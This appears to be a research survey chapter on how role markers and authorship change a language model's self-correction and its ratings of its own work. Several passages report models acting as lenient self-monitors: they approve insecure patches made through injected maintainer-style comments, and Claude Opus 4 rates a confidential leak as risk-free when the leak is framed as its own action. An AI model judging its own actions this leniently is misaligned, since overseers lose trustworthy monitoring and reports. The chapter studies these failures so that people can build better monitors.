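Huang and colleagues also used an AI judge to look for errors and false assumptions that GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies, and it found them in 14% of turns. For the 96 cases in the three most common categories, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had the model answer again. The judge didn't find the original problem in any of the new answers. This suggests that the content of the replies mattered more than their length, but some of the problems might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with the original history.

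Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) included that control in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They had five models complete tasks that a simulated user revealed piece by piece, then replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and regenerated the last answer. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but there were large effects in both directions. On tasks graded pass or fail, the change turned 51% of the failures into passes and 15% of the passes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 for function calls but fell by 0.133 for code, perhaps because the model can often build on its earlier code.

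Padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference. For 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, the team also regenerated the last answer with the history unchanged. Answers that followed neutral replies scored 0.358 higher on average than these regenerated answers, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the gain. The model had generated the original replies itself, so this is better evidence than planted errors that a model's own words can harm its later answers. But the neutral replies removed useful content along with misleading content, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mistakes.

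Deleting an agent's mistake from its history doesn't undo the mistake's effects. If an agent has moved a file to the wrong folder and the move is deleted from its history, the agent may look for the file in the right folder. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) studies this situation. It also describes an earlier experiment in which agents repeated a failed call most often after the software had deleted the failed step. Deletion removes the wording that a model might copy, but it also removes the warning that the call doesn't work. The description used in *Feedback That Backfires* removes only the wording and keeps the warning.

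## The same mistake under a user label and an assistant label

The running-sum study planted wrong totals only under the assistant's marker, so it could not show whether the marker mattered. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake under both markers and counted how often models recovered. The simplest item pairs the question "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" with the wrong answer "The answer is 3." In the assistant version, the wrong answer is a prefill at the start of the model's reply, and the model continues after it. In the user version, the wrong answer follows the question in the user's message, and the model then begins its reply.

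In an example from the 2026 revision of the paper, the model did not correct the wrong prefilled answer and ended its turn. When the same sentence was in the user's message, the model objected and explained at some length that 1 + 1 is 2. Tsui calls this failure to correct errors in text marked as the assistant's the "self-correction blind spot", and argues that the model has the knowledge it needs but doesn't use it.

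### How large the gap is

Tsui measures how often a model reaches the correct final answer with the error in each place. The blind spot is

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the assistant's turn})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

or zero if the model never recovers from an error in the user's message. A score of 0 means that the model recovers equally often in both places, and a score of 1 means that it never recovers in the assistant's turn. For example, one version of Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 55.6% of errors in the user's message and 36.3% in the assistant's turn, which gives 1 − 0.363/0.556 = 0.347. Tsui had already trained this version on examples of self-correction. Before that training, the figures were 65.2% and 1.9%, and the blind spot was 0.971.

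Because the score is a ratio, a small difference in recovery rates can produce the same score as a large one. On a harder set of problems, the original Llama model recovered from 18.1% of errors in the user's message and 2.0% of errors in the assistant's turn. Its score was 0.889, the same as that of a model with recovery rates of 90% and 10%.

The benchmark has three sets of problems. SCLI5 contains 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as the claim that C is the letter after A. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 put one mistake into the worked solution of each of 1,313 school math problems, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked that the mistake led to a wrong answer. PRM800K-SC has 448 harder math problems, with solutions in which a language model made a genuine error. Gemini also graded the final answers. On a sample of 238, Gemini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all gave the same grade 95.0% of the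 time.

Across 14 open-weight models that answered without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table gives the models' average accuracy in percent. For the last three rows, Tsui added one word after the error in the assistant's turn.

| Condition | Trivial questions | School math | Harder math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the user's message | 91.0 | 88.1 | 62.0 |
| Error in the assistant's turn | 49.9 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
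| Assistant's turn, plus "However" | 89.7 | 60.2 | 43.8 |
| Assistant's turn, plus "But" | 92.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Assistant's turn, plus "Wait" | 95.7 | 79.6 | 50.4 |

On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in the assistant's turn, while Qwen3-32B, with thinking turned off, recovered from 0.4%. The blind spot also appeared outside mathematics, averaging 62.8% when four models had to keep track of objects that people were swapping or solve logic puzzles.

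Few commercial models accept prefills, but Tsui tested two from Anthropic that did. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, had an average blind spot of 41.4%. Its gap was widest on the trivial questions, where it recovered from 99.7% of errors in the user's message and 42.7% of those in the assistant's turn. Anthropic's current models no longer accept such prefills, so outsiders can't repeat the test on them.

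Reasoning models mostly had small blind spots, and some were negative. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91.6% of the school math errors in the assistant's turn and 88.9% in the user's message. The 8-billion-parameter version was an exception, with a blind spot of 0.49 on the trivial questions. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without thinking, using the same weights. Its average accuracy after an error in the assistant's turn was 4.5% with thinking off and 89.4% with thinking on. Most frontier models are now trained to reason, so the 64.5% average probably doesn't apply to them.

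### Where the gap comes from

Tsui traces the blind spot to assistants' training examples. People who write or rate model answers prefer polished ones, so the examples rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in public training sets. In ordinary instruction data, the median example had none, and at most 5% had more than one. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170, although those texts are much longer.

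To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning traces, and the model's average blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself. Some of the improvement is an artifact of the ratio, because accuracy with errors in the user's message fell on two of the three problem sets. But most of it is real, since accuracy on school math with errors in the assistant's turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Tsui measured this on planted errors, and experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to correct those and still miss the errors it makes on its own.

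Tsui then looked for the effect of the role marker inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each school math problem $i$, Tsui recorded the model's activations $h_i$ at the last token of the error, once in each version, and averaged the differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{assistant}} - h_i^{\text{user}}\right)$$

Both versions contain the same problem and error, so averaging should leave mainly the effect of changing the role. Tsui calls $d$ the conversational-role direction. From the middle layers onward, the directions computed from different problem sets were more similar than expected by chance.

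If this direction helps to suppress correction, subtracting it should make the model correct more errors. Tsui subtracted three times $d$ at one layer while the model processed an error in the assistant's turn, without changing the text. On school math, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8% and Qwen's from 19.0% to 31.4%. Adding $d$ instead lowered accuracy to 0.0% and 16.3%. With a random vector of the same length, accuracy was 1.9% and 19.1%, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the improvement.

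The direction also raised accuracy on the harder math problems. The controls worked less well on the trivial questions. The direction raised Llama's accuracy from 13.6% to 48.6%, but the random vector cut it to zero, and all three vectors gave similar results for Qwen. Llama recovered from 65.2% of the school math errors when they were in the user's message, so the rise to 25.8% with steering closed only a little over a third of the gap.

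At a strength of five, Llama sometimes wrote an assistant marker before it corrected the error, as if the text so far had been a user's message. The direction may therefore encode whose turn it is, along with any tendency to check for mistakes.

### What "Wait" does

When reasoning models continue after a planted error, they often begin with "Wait". QwQ-32B did so on 72.5% of the school math problems. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error for the 14 other models, their average blind spot fell by 89.3% without any training.

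At the layer Tsui examined, "Wait" barely moved the activations along the conversational-role direction. The shift was 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen, in units where the steering experiment used strengths from 1 to 5. The word therefore seems to work almost entirely by some means other than making the assistant's turn look more like a user's message internally. Tsui suggests that models have learned from their original training text that such words come before a second look. On the trivial questions, "Wait" may also simply keep the model from stopping after a complete reply such as "The answer is 3.", since a turn can hardly end on "Wait".

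Kou, Hou and colleagues (October 2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of open-weight models. They examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning applied directly to base models that almost never wrote it. Accuracy on a standard set of math problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. Fourteen other models started from similar base models but learned from reasoning traces, and 13 of them picked up the word, with a median of about 3.5 uses per 1,000 tokens.

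This supports Tsui's view that models get their correction words from training examples. It fits less well with Tsui's suggestion that reinforcement learning encourages self-correction. Tsui based that suggestion on how often such words appear in the output of models trained that way, but the models may have inherited the words from earlier training. Kou and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model to begin sentences with "Wait," and then applied reinforcement learning. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A model can evidently get better at mathematics without using the word, though it may still correct itself using different words.

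To find out whether "wait" signals a real problem, the team gave OLMo-3 partial solutions in two versions, one correct and one with a planted arithmetic error. They recorded whether the word appeared in the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, it followed 73.7% of the flawed solutions and 25.4% of the correct ones. A standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

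where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Here $d'$ is about 1.29, up from 0.77 before reinforcement learning. The word does carry information about errors, but false alarms are common. If 5% of steps contained an error and these rates held, only about 13% of the steps followed by "wait" would be wrong.

Kou and colleagues also tested whether an inserted "Wait," causes revision when nothing is wrong, but they call the test inconclusive. They chose correct steps that the model had originally continued without revising, inserted either "Wait," or the neutral word "Next,", and let the model continue. An AI judge found that, after reinforcement learning, the model revised the step 20.8% of the time after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,". But the judge agreed only weakly with human labels and missed nearly three quarters of the revisions people identified. An automatic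 check for changed values found no difference between the two words, but this check was even less reliable. Another model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes the check had flagged.

Tsui counts a response as successful if it reaches the right final answer, so the result doesn't depend on what counts as a revision. Adding "Wait" raised average accuracy on school math from 18.3% to 79.6%, so the models did correct the planted errors. But every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so it can't be used to measure how often the same word would make a model abandon a correct answer.

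### Role, position and authorship

Tsui inserted the error in both versions, so the experiment includes no sampled text. Llama would have treated a sampled "The answer is 3." the same way as the prefilled one. The gap comes from where the words appear, and the name "self-correction" is misleading if readers take it to mean that the model recognized the error as its own.

The versions differ in more than the role marker. After a prefilled answer, the model is partway through its turn, but the reply may already be complete, so it can naturally stop there. After a user's message, it has to write something, and a user who supplies an answer along with a question may well want it checked. The wrong answer is probably also more surprising under the assistant's marker, since users make mistakes that a trained assistant rarely would. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate role from turn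 position, and limits the claim to "conversational role rather than authorship".

The steering test partly addresses this objection, because steering raised the rate of correction while the text and the position of the turn stayed the same. The need to start a new reply therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the steering direction came from comparing the same two versions, so it may represent position as much as role.

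Planted errors may also make the blind spot look larger than it is in ordinary use. Tsui collected mistakes that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. The models reached the correct answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 4.3% of its own errors in one set of math problems, compared with 65.2% of planted errors in school math. Natural errors tend to occur on problems that a model finds hard, so it often can't fix them under either label. When Tsui left out two sources of olympiad-level problems, the rates on one benchmark rose, but only to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

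Even these small figures don't establish an effect of role. Tsui selected errors that the models had failed to correct, so the recovery rate in the assistant's turn was zero by construction. Imagine that a model corrects a certain kind of mistake half the time, whichever label the mistake carries. If we keep only the mistakes it left uncorrected and show them again in a user's message, it will correct half of them, producing a gap of 50 percentage points even though the label has no effect. A fairer test would resample the model's continuations from the same errors in its own turn and compare that recovery rate with the rate in the user's message.

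Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems could reduce the blind spot by passing one model's output to another as input. The results on natural errors suggest that changing the marker alone would get models of this size to correct at most about one mistake in ten. The next section covers whether models also judge their own actions more leniently under the assistant's marker.

### Which role's facts a model accepts

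In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, first released in 2025, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026) removed the difference in turn position. In their conversations, the user and the assistant take turns contradicting each other. For example, the user says that a chair is black, the assistant later says that it is gray, and the user then asks for its color. Neither answer is correct, so knowledge doesn't help, and the model always begins a new reply. The assistant makes the last claim about the object's color in half of the conversations, and the user does in the other half. A second set assigns numbers to letters instead of colors to objects.

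If $N_{\text{user}}$ answers match the user's statement and $N_{\text{assistant}}$ match the assistant's, the bias is

$$\frac{N_{\text{user}} - N_{\text{assistant}}}{N_{\text{user}} + N_{\text{assistant}}}$$

The score runs from −1, when the model always follows the assistant, to +1, when it always follows the user. The team tested 52 models. The scores below are calculated from the answer counts they report.

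| Model | Letters and numbers | Objects and colors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | +0.53 | +0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on R1's reasoning | +0.08 | +0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, base | +0.17 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | +0.32 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on R1's reasoning | −0.03 | +0.51 |
| GPT-4o | +0.70 | +0.86 |
| GPT-5 | −0.12 | +0.71 |
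| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.03 | −0.12 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models favor the user, while base models and reasoning models are close to neutral. The Llama results fit this pattern well, but the others fit it less well. The Qwen base model already leaned toward the user, and GPT-5 strongly favored the user on colors but not on numbers. The bias doesn't depend on the artificial format. When the team rewrote the letters and numbers as everyday claims, such as how many paperclips are in a jar, the models' scores correlated strongly with their original ones.

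A model that always repeats the latest statement will score zero, because each role comes last equally often, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a model weighs both roles equally. Reasoning models seem to do roughly this. Pan and colleagues read 100 reasoning traces from each of two models. The model chose the most recent value, regardless of which role had stated it, in 88 traces from QwQ-32B and 65 from a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning. Only a few traces showed a preference for either role.

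To find out which kinds of training affect the bias toward the user, the team trained two instruction-tuned models further in different ways. Training on human preferences, which makes the answers that people favor more likely, increased the bias in both models. Training on worked reasoning reduced it. A dataset designed to make models less inclined to agree with users had only a slight effect, so the bias may not be the same as flattery.

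The balance is also easy to change deliberately. A few hundred steps of training on these conversations moved models toward either role, with little effect on their scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. Models trained only on letters and numbers also shifted on colors and in debates about philosophy and public policy. Post-training can evidently change how much weight a model gives to text under a role marker, regardless of the text's content.

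Ortega and colleagues' argument would support favoring the user if the assistant's statements were the model's own guesses, since a guess is not evidence. But the researchers wrote both the user's and the assistant's lines, so this experiment doesn't test whether models recognize their own guesses either.

Its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models accept whatever appears under the assistant's marker. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct left nearly all of Tsui's planted school math errors uncorrected in the assistant's turn, yet it sided with the user in 97.4% of the conversations about colors. The tasks are very different, but the position of the text also differs. Tsui's errors were in a reply that the model was still writing, while the colors were in completed turns. The blind spot may therefore be mainly a tendency not to interrupt an unfinished reply. An experimenter could test this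 by putting "The answer is 3." in a completed assistant turn, following it with a neutral user message, and counting how often the model corrects the sum.

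## Models rating their own code and actions

Coding agents often review their own work. A developer might ask a model to fix a bug and then ask, in the same chat, whether its patch (the code changes) is ready to merge. Similarly, some safety monitors use the same model that proposed an action to rate how risky it is. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models often rate the same patch or action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that it is their own. They call this effect self-attribution bias.

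Tsui's experiment varied the role label and the position of a planted error. Khullar and colleagues also varied who wrote the text, so they could separate the effect of the text being in the assistant's turn from the effect of the model having written it.

### Who wrote the patch and where it appears

The team tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the main coding task, models wrote patches for real bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of problems in open-source software. The project's own tests determined whether each patch worked. Models then rated the correctness of the patches on a ten-point scale.

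Each patch appeared in one of three places. In the baseline, it was in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn condition, it was in a completed assistant turn, and the user's next message asked for a rating. In the same-turn condition, a single assistant reply contained both the patch and the rating.

AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch is rated higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The table shows the results for patches that GPT-5 wrote.

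| Rater | User's message | Previous assistant turn | Same assistant turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (the author) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ratings close to GPT-5's | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If we pair working and failing patches at random, GPT-5 rates about 1% of the pairs in the wrong order in the baseline and about 11% in the same-turn condition. AUROC fell because the failing patches gained more points than the working ones. An equal increase for every patch would not have changed it, since AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. The scale's limit of 10 may explain part of the difference, since a working patch rated 9 can gain only one point, while a failing patch rated 4 can gain six.

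The table compares two raters on the same patches, so Claude might just be less sensitive to the format. To check this, the team had the models rate one another's patches and measured how much the ratings rose from the baseline when the patch was in the assistant's turn. Ratings rose most when the rater had written the patch.

The near-perfect AUROC figures may not generalize. A commenter on the team's LessWrong post, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, noticed that most models rated GPT-5's patches no higher than GPT-5-nano's, though GPT-5-nano is a much smaller model. That is odd if the raters can tell working patches from failing ones almost perfectly.

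### Unsafe patches and risky actions

To test safety, the researchers added code comments disguised as maintainers' notes, with instructions to make insecure changes. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, so every patch contained a vulnerability. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation implied that the model had written it.

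A modest change in ratings can have an effect this large if a system uses a cutoff. Suppose a monitor's ratings of unsafe patches follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the system approves any patch rated above 7. It will approve about 2.3% of the unsafe patches. If every rating rises by two points, the system will approve about 25%.

Some individual ratings changed far more than that. In one simulation, an AI assistant handled a company's email under threat of replacement and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as the model's own action. Extreme changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

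Letting Claude Sonnet 4 use more hidden reasoning tokens when it rated unsafe code did not consistently reduce the bias, though in some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning. The researchers suggest that it weakened because the conversation as a whole, which lacked the reasoning behind the patch, became more off-policy.

Placing text in the assistant's turn can also change how a model rates it, even when the model did not write it, but the direction varies. In 200 prewritten computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails, models often rated an action as less risky when it appeared as their own. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers forced them to click it. The team left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken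 the harmful action. Those models might have rated the action as very risky, so leaving these cases out may exaggerate the bias.

Prewritten essays about ethical dilemmas gave a different result. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated them as less harmful by 0.74 points on average when they were presented as its own, but seven of the ten models rated them as more harmful, with a difference of 2.42 points for Gemma 3 27B. Placing text in the assistant's turn therefore isn't enough to make models consistently lenient. Models were most clearly lenient when the text in that turn was their own writing.

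### Telling the model who wrote it

Authorship can be stated, as in "you wrote this", or implied by the position of the text. To test stated authorship, Khullar and colleagues kept insecure patches in the user's message and told the rater that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or did not name an author. Each rater's average scores were usually within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Moving a model's own patch into the assistant's turn had a much larger effect.

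Half a point can still matter near a cutoff. In the example above, it would raise the share of unsafe patches approved from 2.3% to about 4.8%.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of similar size with newer models. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 items from a list of 200 prewritten ideas for a story. The models then rated the selections, labelled "your own selection" or "another language model", on a seven-point scale. Half the labels were false, and the team matched selections that each judge had scored similarly without labels.

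The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points relative to the "other" label, or about 7% of the range from 1 to 7. The actual source of the selection had almost no effect (0.02 points), and the label had the same effect whether it was true or false. Six of the ten judges both raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label.

When the team repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a 1-to-10 scale but lowered feasibility scores. Stated authorship can evidently change a rating, but the change is small and isn't always favorable.

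Anthropic tests its models for this kind of bias before using them to grade other models. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which Anthropic gave models transcripts of an agent's work, some with unacceptable actions, and attributed the work to either Claude or another company's model. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favored the transcripts attributed to Claude by less than 0.2 points out of ten. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, especially when its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude.

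Anthropic took the transcripts in that test from a weaker model that was not among the graders, to exclude any effect of graders recognizing their own work. The test therefore isolates the effect of telling graders who wrote a transcript, but it can't rule out the larger bias that Khullar and colleagues found when a model's own output is in the assistant's turn.

Telling a model who wrote a text may have more effect when it contradicts what the text's position in the conversation implies. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues described earlier, a model stuck to its first answer when it could see it, but not when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. A similar statement might make a model less lenient toward a patch in the assistant's turn. An experimenter could test this by telling GPT-5 that another model wrote the patch in its previous turn, then comparing its ratings with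 the baseline.

### Does the model defend an earlier choice?

The bias can occur without live sampling. In the previous-turn condition, the researchers saved GPT-5's patch and inserted it into a new context as a prefill, so the model sampled none of the patch's tokens in that context. GPT-5's AUROC still fell from 0.99 to 0.92.

The lower figure of 0.89 in the same-turn condition doesn't show that sampling adds anything, because the surrounding text was different too. Khullar and colleagues also describe this condition inconsistently. In their methods section, they say the model wrote and rated each patch in one reply without prefilling, but in their limitations section, they say the patches came from a model whose instructions hadn't asked for a rating.

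A model might also approve its own bad patches because it repeats the mistake it made when writing them. If GPT-5 misunderstands a bug, it may write a patch that fixes the wrong thing and then approve the patch for the same reason. But this would happen wherever the patch appeared. In the baseline, where the same patches appeared in a user's message, GPT-5 distinguished good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, so it could recognize most of its mistakes. The team's post also reports that models showed little leniency toward their own patches in the baseline.

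People often defend choices they have already made, and a model trained to be consistent may do something similar. Kumaran and colleagues found that when a second model supposedly disagreed with it, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 39.2% of the time if it could see its first answer and 85.0% if it couldn't. They suggest that the model uses the visible answer as a substitute for the evidence that led to it. A model rating its own patch can still check the code, but it may treat the code's presence in the assistant's turn as a sign that someone has already checked it.

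Comparisons between raters show that models are usually more lenient with their own patches than with patches from other models. A general commitment to whatever is in the assistant's turn wouldn't produce this difference, so an explanation based on commitment also has to account for how the model distinguishes its own patches from others. One possibility is self-recognition, and the next section discusses internal signs of it.

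### Do models just prefer familiar text?

Researchers had already found a related effect called self-preference, in which a model that judges several texts favors the ones it wrote. Self-attribution bias differs in that a model's rating of a single text changes with the text's apparent source.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare news summaries written by models and people. All three favored their own summaries. GPT-4 could identify its own summary in a pair 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries better or worse, the models' preference for them rose or fell roughly in proportion. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, although the researchers say the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

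They also swapped the authorship labels on the summaries. On one of two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary falsely labeled as their own. The swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or with Llama 2.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation: judges like text that they find familiar. They measured familiarity with perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprise per token:

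$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Most of the open-weight judges tested favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and this preference was about equally strong whether or not the judge had written the answer.

GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference in their study, though they couldn't measure its perplexities. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% when they preferred the other model's answer. Its bias score was the difference between these rates, 0.520. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons. The remaining cases may have been unusually close, so even an impartial judge might have agreed with people less often in those cases.

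Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the measured self-preference comes from difficult comparisons. They took questions on which a judge had given a worse answer than another model and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. Then they replaced that answer with a comparably bad one from a third model. If $s_J(a, b)$ is the probability that judge $J$ votes for $a$ over $b$, the self-preference on a question is

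$$\Delta = s_J(o_J, o_R) - s_J(o_K, o_R)$$

where $o_J$ is the judge's own bad answer, $o_K$ the third model's bad answer and $o_R$ the better one. A judge that is simply confused should vote for both bad answers about equally often.

By this measure, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in four earlier experimental setups. On a reading test, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5%, which was 7.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Real self-preference remained in some cases, such as a set of general requests where Gemma 2 9B gave its own inferior answers 43.5%, which was 22.9 points more than it gave comparable answers from other models.

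Other recent studies also find less self-preference than earlier work suggested. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. When Chae and colleagues removed the labels from the story selections, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The advantage disappeared after they accounted for how good the selections were and how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

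Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. However, every selection used the same prewritten sentences in random order, so its perplexity would depend only weakly on who chose it. The result is therefore not a strong test of a preference for low-perplexity text.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) provides a more direct test by comparing outputs with similar perplexity. It uses a ratio that is above 1 when judges favor their own outputs. Among the lowest-perplexity outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a medical one. For coding outputs that judges identified as their own, the ratio was 1.88. Perplexity therefore doesn't explain all of the self-preference on the coding task, and recognition may contribute.

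A preference for familiar wording can't by itself explain self-attribution bias, because a patch has the same wording in a user's message as in the assistant's turn. But how surprising a text is to a model also depends on context. GPT-5's patch is probably least surprising to GPT-5 in its own turn, after a request to fix the bug, and another model's patch would usually be more surprising there. If raters are lenient toward text that is unsurprising in context, they will be most lenient toward their own patches in their own turn.

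Researchers could use an open-weight model, whose token probabilities they can measure, to test whether a model is lenient toward its own patches because their text is probable. They would need patches from another source that are as probable in the assistant's turn as the model's own. If the model is equally lenient toward both, the probability of the text explains its leniency. If it is still more lenient toward its own patches, something else about them must matter.

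### Reviewing in a fresh context

Khullar and colleagues say that developers can avoid the bias fairly easily by copying the transcript and the action into a new context and asking for the rating there. This recreates the baseline condition, in which GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.99. Using a new context takes more compute than asking a follow-up question, because the follow-up can reuse the key-value cache from the original conversation.

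Anthropic's *Best practices*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, also recommends a fresh context for code review. The reviewer sees the changes and the criteria for judging them, but not the reasoning behind them. The guide warns that a reviewer told to look for problems will usually report some even if the work is sound, so it recommends asking only for problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

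A fresh context may help little with some kinds of review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that were found. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6%, and a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.26$). A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a new session.

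The data are weak. Song excluded one of the three runs of single reviews in the original session because there was no way to confirm that its records were unedited model output. With that run included, the advantage of a new session would have been statistically significant. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) points out that the reviewer in the new session couldn't see the original request, so the comparison changed both the session and the reviewer's access to the request.

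Planted errors are also a poor test of self-attribution bias. A model probably wouldn't write most of them itself, and Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was usually weak for text the rater hadn't written. A better test would use the mistakes Claude made while writing the original documents and code.

The same problem affects how developers test monitors. If they test with a fixed collection of patches from other models, a follow-up question in the same conversation may seem to work as well as a fresh context. They might then choose a cutoff that lets through far more bad patches when the model reviews its own work. To find the real error rate, they need to test each monitor on its own outputs, in the conversation format they plan to use.

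This matters for confessions, a method in which a model answers a request and then reports on its own conduct in a later turn. A commenter who works on confessions asked under the team's *Self-Attribution Bias* post whether models go easier on themselves in this format. The commenter concluded that they do after seeing how models rated their own patches and those of other models.

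## What changes inside a model when it reads its own text

If a model is more lenient toward its own patches than toward another model's, its computation must differ between the two cases. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for such differences in open-weight models and found that post-trained models are more certain about what comes next when they wrote the text so far. They also found that when asked whether someone prefilled their reply, models rely on a separate mechanism.

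### Five models reading one another's answers

Five assistant models answered the same 20 questions, such as "What causes earthquakes?" The models had 27 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and Yi families. Each model then read all five sets of answers while the researchers recorded the entropy of its next-token predictions. The models sampled no text at this stage, and each received its own saved answers as supplied text, just like the others'.

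When the answers appeared under the assistant's marker, each of the five models had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. One model writing unusually predictable prose can't explain this. If Llama did, for example, the other four models should also have had their lowest average entropy on Llama's answers.

Llama also read the answers in a user's message and with no markers. Its own answers still had the lowest entropy in both formats, but the gap was widest under the assistant's marker, so both the marker and the text affect entropy.

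The entropy gap grows with model size. It was near zero for models of about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats for those of about 70 billion. A drop of 0.4 nats is like going from three equally likely next tokens to two. The paper's abstract describes entropy as three to four times lower on-policy across size classes, but the smallest models don't fit that description in this comparison.

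The difference was larger in a less controlled comparison, where Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages without chat markers. These texts also differ in format and kind, so much of the difference may have nothing to do with who wrote them.

The effect persisted when the models played a character. When all five wrote and read as pirates, or as scientists, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. The researchers also had Llama write under one of eight personas and read under the same or a different one. Entropy was lowest when the two personas matched, especially when both were the default assistant.

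*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a companion paper, measured how strongly such results depend on the instructions. Llama answered a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. It then reread each answer under either the same role or the generic instruction "You are a helpful assistant". Average surprise over the first 20 tokens was two to three times as high under the generic instruction, and the difference shrank as Llama read on. Because Llama had written all the answers itself, the extra surprise came from the mismatch with the instructions.

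### Is sampled text bound to have low entropy?

It is partly true that a model's own text is easy for it to predict, because the model samples tokens it considers likely. If it samples from its distribution $P$ at the standard temperature of 1, the average surprise of its tokens equals its average entropy. When another writer with distribution $Q$ supplies the next token, the model's expected surprise is the entropy of $Q$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, so any mismatch between $Q$ and $P$ adds surprise.

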